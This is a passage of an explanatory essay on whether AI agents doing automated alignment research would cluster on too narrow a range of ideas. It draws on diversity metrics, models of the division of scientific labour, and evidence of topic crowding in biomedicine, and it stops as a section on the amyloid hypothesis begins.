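# Would automated alignment research explore too narrow a space of ideas?

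## What is automated alignment research, and what would make it too narrow?

Automated alignment research uses AI agents to do work that human researchers have so far done to try to make AI systems safe. Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher picks a fault in a model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), trains the model in a new way, and measures whether the fault has become rarer. Other researchers study the internal workings of models, look for ways to supervise systems more capable than people, or work on theory. In an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual alignment research, which can be checked mainly by humans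 thinking about it.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model reads the result of its last action and picks the next one, until it finishes or uses up its budget. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "autonomous research agent" only for a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage, which excludes a chatbot answering a single question.

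Alignment research can be automated to different degrees. With little automation, a person runs the project and a model completes code or summarises papers. With more, an agent takes over a whole stage, such as generating ideas. With even more, agents run the full research cycle on a problem that people have set. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 one open problem and a way to score solutions, then left the copies to propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. They used the term "automated alignment researcher" for an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, tests them and reports the results with little human direction.

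*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places work of this sort at an early stage because humans still choose the targets and broad directions. In the later stage it describes, agents invent research paradigms and the metrics that go with them, and humans review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the research. Agents can be narrow only in their methods while humans pick the problems, but they can also be narrow in what they study once they pick the problems themselves.

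The question is pressing because AI models now help build their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct ten alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an audit of those ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Carlsmith argues that if safety work has to wait for slow and scarce humans while capability research does not, the humans will probably run out of time. Cost is another reason to automate, since Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour in model use, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

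### The worry, in premises

One can set out the concern about narrowness as an argument:

1. Copies of a few models come to do most alignment research.
2. The ideas that those copies propose cluster in a small part of the space of possible approaches.
3. An approach that alignment turns out to need may lie outside the cluster.
4. Nobody notices the gap before it matters.

If all four hold, a research programme could be busy and successful by its own measures and still fail because it never tried something it needed.

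Given current trends, it is reasonable to forecast that copies of a model will do most alignment research. Experiments are needed to find out whether their ideas cluster. It is plausible that they would, since Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, training data and training processes to make the output of agents more correlated than human research. Human researchers share textbooks and fashions too, so it is unclear how large the difference is. The value of an approach outside the cluster depends on the problem. Where several methods would work about equally well, clustering does little harm, and it may just mean that the agents have found a good method.

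Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anybody would notice if the research were too narrow. They count steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, among the hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also describe a harm that can occur even when no approach is missing. Ten papers that all rest on one unexamined assumption are weaker evidence that a system can be trusted than ten independent papers, and a reader who counts them as independent will be overconfident in the system.

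Anthropic, which builds these agents, offers a reply in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The account suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work, because agents could stumble on what a gifted researcher would have guessed. But more experiments help in this way only to the extent that they differ from earlier ones, and the same account reports that agents without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas.

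### Repetition, agreement and omission

"Too narrow" can describe three different conditions, with different remedies.

Repetition is when one model gives much the same answer each time it gets the same request. Agreement is when different agents, or different models, arrive at the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both on open-ended requests such as slogans and metaphors. They drew 50 answers per request from each model and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for an exact match and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

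Neither condition implies the other. Several models could each keep repeating a few ideas, but different ones, and then a mixed team would restore the variety. Or each model could explore a wide range of ideas that the others also cover, and then a mixed team would add little. Copies of one model working in parallel can agree because they are copies, or because they read about one another's successes on a shared forum, which is a result of how someone organised the team.

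Omission occurs when a whole research programme leaves out certain questions, and it can happen even when the programme's ideas are nothing alike. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents improve a model by raising its benchmark scores, so the agents can't work on a failure that no benchmark measures. Such a programme could try thirty different methods on every problem it takes up and still miss an important problem. The cause may be how people chose the problems, or that research is easy to automate when the problems are outcome-gradable (a computer can score their solutions). A more inventive model would not remove either cause.

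### Narrow compared with what?

Idea diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, while novelty is how far a single idea is from existing work. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) measures the two separately. It counts an idea as novel if no paper in the relevant literature has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and it measures diversity by comparing the generated ideas with each other. A set of ideas can have either property without the other, since fifty copies of one new proposal have no diversity and a representative sample of textbook methods contains nothing new.

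Quality is also distinct from novelty and diversity. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experienced researchers score ideas on several scales. Novelty scores had almost no correlation with feasibility scores (−0.07) and a modest one with expected effectiveness scores (0.36). Adding bad proposals can widen a set of research ideas, and *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) warns that diversity can come at the expense of quality.

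A measure of diversity also means little without a suitable baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Jiang and colleagues, whose baseline was the similarity of randomly paired answers, mostly to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Some of the effect remained, since the original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so the experiment could not show that the models' answers were more alike than people's.

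Automated alignment research could be judged too narrow by either of two standards. The first is what human researchers would have tried with the same problem and budget. This is measurable, at least in principle, though human researchers may themselves crowd into too few topics. The second is the feasible division of effort that would give the greatest chance of success. People ultimately care about this second standard, but nobody can observe it, because it depends on the prospects of approaches that no one has tried. Agents could meet one standard and fail the other, since they might be less varied than humans and still varied enough, or more varied and still miss what was needed.

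### Measuring the spread of ideas

The simplest measure is a duplicate rate. Si, Yang and Hashimoto generated 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics and called an idea a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea on that topic exceeded 0.8. About 200 per topic were not duplicates. The rate also depends on which ideas are compared. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* uses the same threshold but compares each idea with all the others, earlier and later. If ten ideas consisted of five identical pairs, five would be unique under the first rule and none under the second.

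Shannon entropy starts from categories. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, among them self-training, distillation, data filtering and "other", and then asked how evenly the agents active at a given moment were spread. If a share $p_i$ of the agents is working in family $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Suppose nine agents split 5, 2, 1 and 1 over four families. The family with five agents adds $\tfrac{5}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{5} \approx 0.47$ bits, the family with two adds 0.48, and each lone agent adds 0.35, for a total entropy of about 1.66 bits. The entropy would be $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if all nine agents were in different families, and zero if they were all in the same one. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of families, which is the number of equally popular families that would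 have the same entropy.

| How nine agents divide | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of families | Evenness, with eleven families available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.58 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1 | 1.66 | 3.2 | 0.48 |
| one in each of nine | 3.17 | 9 | 0.92 |

Evenness, in the last column, is entropy divided by its maximum, the $\log_2$ of the number of families available. Chen and colleagues use it because they studied ten alignment failures with between seven and ten families each, so the maximum entropy ranges from 2.81 to 3.32 bits and raw entropies are not comparable. Nine agents cannot reach an evenness of 1 over eleven families.

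Entropy also depends on the period it covers. Chen and colleagues compute it over a sliding window of 41 successive methods, while Wen and colleagues take a snapshot across agents. If a team's agents all moved together from one family to the next, entropy would be zero in every snapshot but well above zero in the window.

The Vendi score, described in Friedman and Dieng (2022), *The Vendi Score*, doesn't require categories. To calculate it for a set of $n$ items, they take the matrix of similarities between every pair, divide each entry by $n$, and find the eigenvalues, which are never negative and sum to 1. The score is the exponential of the entropy of those eigenvalues (with natural logarithms). It is the effective number of distinct items, ranging from 1 if all the items are identical to $n$ if no two are at all similar. Two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1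 and count as about 1.38 ideas. If every pair of ideas is either identical or completely different, the score equals the effective number of families in the table above. Someone still has to choose the similarity function, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a separate measure of quality.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). Entropy over method families combines variety and balance but ignores disparity, so two similar families count as much as two unrelated ones. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data that varied one component at a time. None was perfect, none responded to only one component, and some results changed with the embedding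 model. The Vendi score did fairly well. However, the natural text they used for testing was Wikipedia sentences, which are much shorter and simpler than research proposals.

Entropy also depends on how someone draws the categories. For the nine agents who split 5, 2, 1, 1, merging the two largest families lowers the entropy to 0.99 bits, and dividing the family of five into a three and a two raises it to 2.20, even though the agents' work hasn't changed. The "other" category is especially weak because it counts as one family however many unusual ideas it holds. Chen and colleagues had an agent derive their families from the existing literature, so an approach missing from that literature has no natural place among them.

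How researchers count ideas can matter just as much. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 metaphors about time, four-fifths of which compared it to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 when they counted every comparison in every answer, and 1.86 when they kept only the answers that settled on one.

Text similarity can also be misleadingly low or high. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* notes that an idea should score 1 against a translated or padded version of itself, but doesn't. Conversely, two proposals may have nearly the same wording but differ in an important way. In an experiment on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues, allowing one extra term in the training objective raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7% of the possible improvement. A similarity measure could easily treat two proposals that differed only in that term as duplicates.

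## When does a research community gain from spreading its effort?

A group of researchers can sometimes improve its chance of solving a problem by having some members work on an approach that everyone considers worse. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all agree that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

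### Ten workers and two approaches

The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that $n$ workers on approach A succeed with probability $0.6n/(n+1)$. One worker has a 30% chance, and no number of workers can get above 60%. Approach B is half as good, with a probability of $0.3n/(n+1)$, and whether it succeeds is independent of whether A does. If ten workers are available and $n$ of them choose A, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is

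$$P(n) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.6\,n}{n+1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{0.3\,(10-n)}{11-n}\right).$$

| Workers on A | Workers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 54.0% | 15.0% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 53.3% | 20.0% | 62.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 63.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 51.4% | 24.0% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

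If all ten workers choose the more promising approach, A, the group has a 54.5% chance of success. Putting seven on A and three on B raises that to 63.2%. Most of the gain comes from moving the first worker to B. The tenth worker on A adds about half a percentage point, while a lone worker on B has a 15% chance of success, which helps in the 46% of cases where A fails. After that the exact split hardly matters, since every split from eight and two to five and five is within a percentage point of the best.

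The gain also depends on whether the approaches fail together. If A and B could never both succeed, the best split would be six and four, with a 75.4% chance of success. If B could succeed only when A did, B would add nothing and all ten should work on A. So a second approach is worth most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and counting approaches doesn't show whether they share weaknesses.

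Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, and tries two shapes for the returns to effort. In the first, $n$ workers give method $i$ a chance of $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, where $p_i$ is the method's chance with unlimited effort and $k$ is how quickly it responds to effort. If $p_1$ is the larger, a community of $N$ workers should split whenever

$$\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN .$$

Splitting is therefore right if the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly to extra workers, or their prospects are similar. With ten workers and prospects of 0.6 and 0.3, $k$ has to exceed about 0.07 for splitting to be right. In the second shape, extra workers achieve little until there is a critical mass. If a method needs the whole workforce to realise its prospects, everyone should join the better method.

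### Who would choose the worse approach?

Kitcher argues that selfish scientists might spread out on their own. If each successful approach earns a prize, and everyone working on that approach has an equal chance of winning it, then in the ten-worker example each of $n$ people on A wins with probability $0.6/(n+1)$. When all ten are on A, that is 5.5%, and a worker who moves alone to B raises their chance to 15%. Workers keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, where everyone has a 7.5% chance and would lower it by switching. In this example, that is also the best split for the group.

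Researchers don't always spread out when their community would gain from it. If approach B needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who switches to it from approach A gains nothing, and the whole community can stay stuck on A. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move several people at once.

Science's priority rule is a real reward of this kind. It gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or none to anyone who comes second. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate researchers among programmes, and argues that it works especially well when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. In a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he considers how the rule can fail, for example when researchers are biased towards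 one type of programme. Crowding then reduces each person's chance of credit, which discourages some from joining, but too many still do.

Competition for priority has other drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that it discourages replication, so the case for the priority rule depends on findings being reliable. In a model that Stein (2021) developed with Ryan Hill, the most important projects attract the most competitors and are the most rushed.

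Copies of one AI model need not have rival interests, because their organiser can give them all the same goal and no reward for being first. If each copy picks the approach it judges most promising, and they all judge alike, all ten will choose A. But with a shared goal, each copy could instead consider which choice would most improve the team's chance of success, as Kitcher's altruistic scientists do, and agree to work on B.

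The copies would then need some way to avoid all making the same choice. An organiser could assign them to approaches, or they could see one another's choices and adjust. They could also choose at random, which requires no communication. If each of the ten copies independently picks B with probability 0.3, the team's average chance of success is 62.3%, less than one percentage point below the best split.

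A shared misjudgement is harder to correct. Suppose everyone believes B's ceiling is 0.1 when it is actually 0.3. Prize-seekers would then all stay on A. Copies that maximised the team's chance would still send two workers to B, giving the team a true chance of 62.7%. But if nobody has thought of B, neither rewards nor a shared goal will lead anyone to work on it.

### Information cascades

Herding means that researchers follow others into a topic or method more than its merits warrant. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can happen even if everyone reasons well and wants the right answer: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

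In a simple version, only one of two methods works, and at the start each is equally likely to be right. Researchers choose in turn. Each researcher has a private hint that points to the right method two times out of three, and can see earlier researchers' choices but not their hints.

1. The first researcher follows her hint, so her choice reveals it.
2. The second does the same if his hint agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can suppose that he follows his own hint. Either way, his choice reveals it.
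3. Suppose that both chose A. The third researcher now knows of two hints for A. Even if her own favours B, the evidence still favours A by two to one, so she chooses A whatever her hint.
4. Her choice therefore tells the fourth researcher nothing. He also knows of just two hints for A, and he chooses A too, as does everyone after him.

A cascade starts once one method is two choices ahead. The probability that it starts on the wrong method is

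$$\frac{(1/3)^2}{(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2} = \frac{1}{5},$$

and it stays at one in five however many researchers follow. If a hundred researchers had pooled their hints, the majority would almost certainly have been right. The later researchers have useful information, but their choices don't reveal it.

Researchers can prevent this by sharing their evidence instead of only their choices. A strict cascade is therefore less likely among AI agents that post their full results for one another. But the cascade model also assumes that each researcher's hint is independent. Copies of one AI model may all start with the same hunch, and then nine copies choosing A are no better evidence for A than one.

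### When less communication helps

Sharing evidence can cause a different problem, because everyone may react to the same unlucky result. Zollman (2007) found this in simulations of a community choosing between two options. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old drug that is known to work 50% of the time and a new one that actually works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug's rate is 50.1% or 49.9%, and each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.

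In each round, doctors who think the new drug is probably better give it to a batch of patients, and the rest use the old one. All the doctors then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They learn nothing from the old drug's results because they already know its success rate. If the new drug is better but every doctor stops using it, they get no more evidence about it and never correct the mistake.

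Zollman compared communities in which every doctor sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The well-connected communities agreed sooner but were more often wrong. A run of unlucky results with the new drug could turn everyone in them against it at once, whereas on a ring only a few doctors saw those results, and others kept testing the drug. Zollman's 2010 version of the model suggests that the benefit comes from diversity that lasts for a while. Strong initial opinions can also provide this diversity, but doctors who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

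*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations at least 10,000 times per setting, varying the better option's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 trials, and the community size from 4 to 100 researchers. Sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, the batches were small and the options were very similar. Otherwise, less communication only slowed learning.

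The reason is statistical noise. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the observed success rate typically misses the true one by about 1.6 percentage points, which is sixteen times the difference between the two drugs. If the better drug worked 60% of the time, one such batch would nearly always show that it was better. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that a community with a difficult problem can improve its accuracy without the drawbacks of cutting communication. Running larger batches is one obvious way. The case for keeping AI agents from reading each other's results is therefore weak where a benchmark clearly separates good methods from bad, and stronger where evidence is scarce and noisy.

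### Exploring a landscape of approaches

So far there have been only two options, and everyone knew what they were. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who have to discover the options as they go. The landscape is a 101-by-101 grid whose edges wrap around. Each square represents an approach to the same topic, with similar approaches close together, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills.

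The simulated researchers start on the flat part and see only their immediate surroundings. "Controls" climb uphill and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. A group of ten followers never found both peaks in 100 runs, while a group of ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs. A population of 400 followers explored 17% of the important squares, compared with 90% for 400 mavericks. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share explored from 17% to 28%, which Weisberg and Muldoon attributed partly to mavericks stimulating the followers.

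*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) shows that much of this was due to programming errors. The code used "greater than or equal to" where the follower rule required "greater than", so an isolated follower on flat ground stepped back and forth between two squares forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. With the errors fixed, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs, ten mavericks in 75%, and ten controls in every run. The mavericks' stimulating effect also disappeared. A hundred followers explored 23% of the important squares on their own and 21% when fifty mavericks joined them.

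Alexander and colleagues point out that researchers can work on different things without having different ways of choosing what to work on. In their simulation, 200 members of a "repulsing swarm" all followed one rule, which included steering away from anyone nearby, and together explored 98% of the important squares in 200 steps. This is encouraging for copies of a model, since identical agents can cover a wide area if their shared rule keeps them apart. But the agents need to know how close their work is to other agents' work.

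Whether copying other researchers helps also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues built landscapes in which an approach is a string of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice can depend on several others. Copying other researchers' improvements made progress much faster when the values followed a regular pattern, and in one setting it cut the average number of steps from 998 to 278. It made no real difference when the values were random, because a change that improved one researcher's combination could spoil another's. Researchers seldom know in advance which type of landscape they are on.

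Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, revised the model and still found that pioneers and followers can complement each other. She thought it implausible that followers would merely repeat finished work, or that scientists would know only about the approaches next to their own. Her "extractors" look for unexplored squares close to others' successes, and her "explorers" look for squares far from anyone's work. When scientists could see and move only one square, groups of only explorers did best for most of the search. When they could see and move three or more, mixed groups did best. Mixed groups were also more dependable. At a range of ten, having 40% explorers cut the standard deviation of the share discovered after 150 steps from 12.5 percentage points to 3.1.

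Two of Thoma's other results apply to AI agents. At a range of ten, extractors found on average more than four times as much of value as explorers, so selecting agents by their individual results would remove the explorers that the group needs. Progress also slowed again when everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, as agents nearly can when they all read the same forum. This apparently happened because extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

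### Diverse groups and able groups

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, model teams of problem solvers. Each solver has a fixed method for improving a solution and gets stuck when the method finds nothing better. Team members take turns, each starting from where the last one got stuck, until nobody can make progress. In their simulations, a team of randomly chosen solvers often beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals had similar methods and got stuck in the same places.

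They also proved that if the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large random team will beat an equally large team of the top performers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every inferior solution can be improved by some type of solver, and that one type is the best on average.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and has no bearing on real teams. Candidates in the pool can be identical, so in a large enough pool the top performers are all copies of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team includes every type of solver, and by assumption some type can always make progress, so the random team does better.

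That is a serious objection to using the theorem as an argument about human experts, who are not clones. It has less force against applying the theorem to AI agents, because an organisation that runs many copies of its best model has built the team of clones. The theorem still doesn't fit AI agents exactly, because a language model's output varies from run to run, and one copy may get past a point where another got stuck. A mixed team also helps only if some member can improve on the clones' solution, and weaker models may not be able to.

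The simulations rely on a particular type of problem, though not on clones. Hong and Page gave each possible solution a random value, so knowing the value of one solution was little help in predicting the value of others. Grim and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), varied the randomness and found that the advantage of diverse teams depended on it. On smoother problems, where good solutions are near other good ones, teams of the best individuals could outperform diverse ones.

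### When concentration is right

A community should concentrate its effort if one approach is sufficiently more promising than the others, and the faster returns diminish, the larger that advantage has to be. In the ten-worker example, returns diminish so fast that at least one worker should go to B unless B's ceiling is below about 2.4%. A difference in promise is rarely enough on its own to justify putting everyone on A. The case for doing so is stronger if B would fail for the same reasons as A.

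Concentration is also right when each extra worker helps as much as the last. Suppose that each worker adds 6 percentage points to A's chance of success, or 3 to B's. Putting all ten workers on A then gives a 60% chance of success, while the seven-three split that was best before gives 47%. Large experiments and long engineering projects may be more like this, since half the necessary effort could achieve nothing.

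Finally, concentration does little harm when results can be checked quickly and with little effort, because a group can try approaches one after another. Suppose the ten workers have time for two rounds, and all of them work on A in the first and, if it fails, on B in the second. Their overall chance of success is 66.9%. The best fixed split of the same total effort gives 67.3%, so the advantage of spreading out shrinks from almost nine percentage points to less than half a point.

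This only works if the workers can tell that A has failed and have B in mind as the next thing to try. They will at least know that A has failed if the problem's outcome can be graded. But when a task is hard to supervise, A may seem to be succeeding when it isn't, and then nobody has a reason to switch to B.

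## Have scientists crowded into the same topics, and has AI added to it?

Most of the evidence on how human researchers spread their effort comes from biomedicine, where databases index millions of papers by the molecules and genes they discuss. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, used 30 years of such papers to build a network that links two molecules if they appear in the same article. Over time, scientists focused increasingly on molecules that were already central to the network.

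The team then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), staying near the centre works well in a new field, where many experiments reveal something new. In a mature field, the efficient strategies involved testing riskier and more distant links as time went on, which is the opposite of what scientists did. Discovery would also have been faster if scientists had published their failed experiments, because others could have avoided repeating them. AI agents that share all their results with one another, including failures, already have this advantage.

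How much weight this deserves depends on what "efficient" means. As Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, the team counted how many experiments it took to find a given share of the links in today's network. A paper that explains how two molecules interact doesn't count as progress by this measure if the link was already known, even if the paper leads to a drug. The target was also limited to the links scientists eventually found, so the simulation can't show what they never found.

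Three of the same researchers studied the rewards in a companion paper. Scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to report a new one, and the ratio hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links got more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The researchers concluded that the extra citations didn't make up for the risk, including that of having nothing to publish.

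### Neglected genes and proteins

By the start of this century, biologists knew that human cells encode more than 20,000 proteins. Over the next decade, most protein research still went to about 2,000 that they had already studied well, according to *The protein bias* (Akst, 2011), an interview with the biochemist Aled Edwards. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), which Edwards co-wrote, gives figures for the 518 human protein kinases, a family that includes many drug targets. The 50 most popular kinases drew 84% of the family's citations up to 2002, and the same 50 still drew 74% in 2009. The 300 least popular drew 5%.

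Research on nuclear receptors, a second family of proteins, suggests that scientists crowd into proteins they have good tools to study, though the popular kinases might simply matter more. Biologists discovered around 30 nuclear receptors in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies then tried to make a chemical probe (a compound that switches a receptor on or off) for every receptor, and succeeded for some. By 2009, the 19 most-cited of the 48 nuclear receptors all had a high-quality probe, compared with 2 of the other 29. Citations to a receptor tended to rise after its probe came out.

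Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate cause from correlation. But the companies tried to make probes for all the receptors, so popularity alone probably didn't determine which ones got a probe. A benchmark may similarly draw alignment researchers to one problem by making it much easier to work on than related problems.

The group also blames how funders judge proposals. Applicants must present preliminary data and explain how the work fits existing knowledge, which is easier for a well-studied protein. Reviewers often dismiss a proposal to study an unknown protein as a "fishing expedition".

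Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, first predicted the number of papers on each human gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how actively different tissues use it. Predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.64, and 15 of the features did almost as well as all 430. Biologists had long suspected that these 15 features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. When the team added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. The 16% of genes that scientists had described by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

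Attention partly follows importance. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be ones that people can't easily do without, or ones that large surveys have linked to human traits. But they receive about 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that too much effort goes to genes that are already well studied. That is plausible, but the two ratios don't prove it, because the best division of effort need not be proportional to importance. If returns to effort diminish slowly, a gene four times as likely to matter could deserve more than four times the work.

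Half of all publications concern just 5% of genes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has grants for exploratory and innovative research that were meant to counter this habit, but they closely reproduced the imbalance.

New methods haven't corrected this crowding either. A genome-wide experiment tests thousands of genes at once, regardless of how well studied they are. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that neglected genes do turn up among the hits, but researchers drop them when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported the same pattern early in the pandemic, when it was too soon to know how much the ignored genes mattered. Producing a wide range of candidates therefore achieves little if a later step keeps only the familiar ones. An AI system that generates varied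 hypotheses and then ranks them could have the same problem.

Drug developers also crowd around the same proteins. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, a model reproduces the number of drugs per target only if developers prefer proteins that others have already tested. This strategy adds about 21 new targets a year, while a single protein is the target of 175 drugs, 17% of the total.

Research on yeast gives a more favourable picture of how scientists choose topics. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) followed three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact. Researchers tended to study the important subjects first, and the subjects at the centre of the field changed much more often than chance would predict. Even so, a preference for familiar subjects slowed innovation.

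### Large fields and star scientists

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a field can explore less widely as it gains researchers. Readers who can't keep up with new papers rely on the ones everybody already knows, and new ideas that arrive too quickly compete for attention until none of them catches on.

They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Across subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

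Large fields also produced fewer disruptive papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on.

| Papers published in the field that year | New papers that are disruptive | New papers among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after allowing for time, but they couldn't rule out other causes. Citations are also an imperfect guide to topics, since two scientists working on different problems may cite the same statistical method. But if the explanation is right, humans who review large amounts of work by automated researchers would fall back on famous papers. The agents themselves may not need to, since they can read far more than people.

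In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer to running an experiment. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the subfields each scientist had been publishing in with similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive. Their paper counts excluded the eminent scientists' own work.

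After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by outsiders (everyone else) rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the outsiders' papers had fully offset the collaborators' decline. The outsiders drew on different literature, and the increase was greatest among the most highly cited papers. Their contributions also rose when the death was sudden, so it is unlikely that the subfield was already changing for a reason related to the death.

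Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. The stars don't seem to have kept them away through influence over grants or journals. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators were close-knit or controlled access to funding and publication. This is the best evidence here that a social cause, and not just the merits of the topics, kept scientists from productive work. AI agents have no careers to protect, so this cause may not affect them, but a model trained on the literature could still favour what a field's leaders wrote.

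### The amyloid hypothesis

Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it can be to tell whether a field is too concentrated, even decades later. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques made of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the "amyloid cascade hypothesis", which holds that the build-up of this fragment starts the disease and leads to the other damage, including the death of nerve cells. Drug companies spent much of the next three decades trying to stop amyloid from forming or to clear it away.

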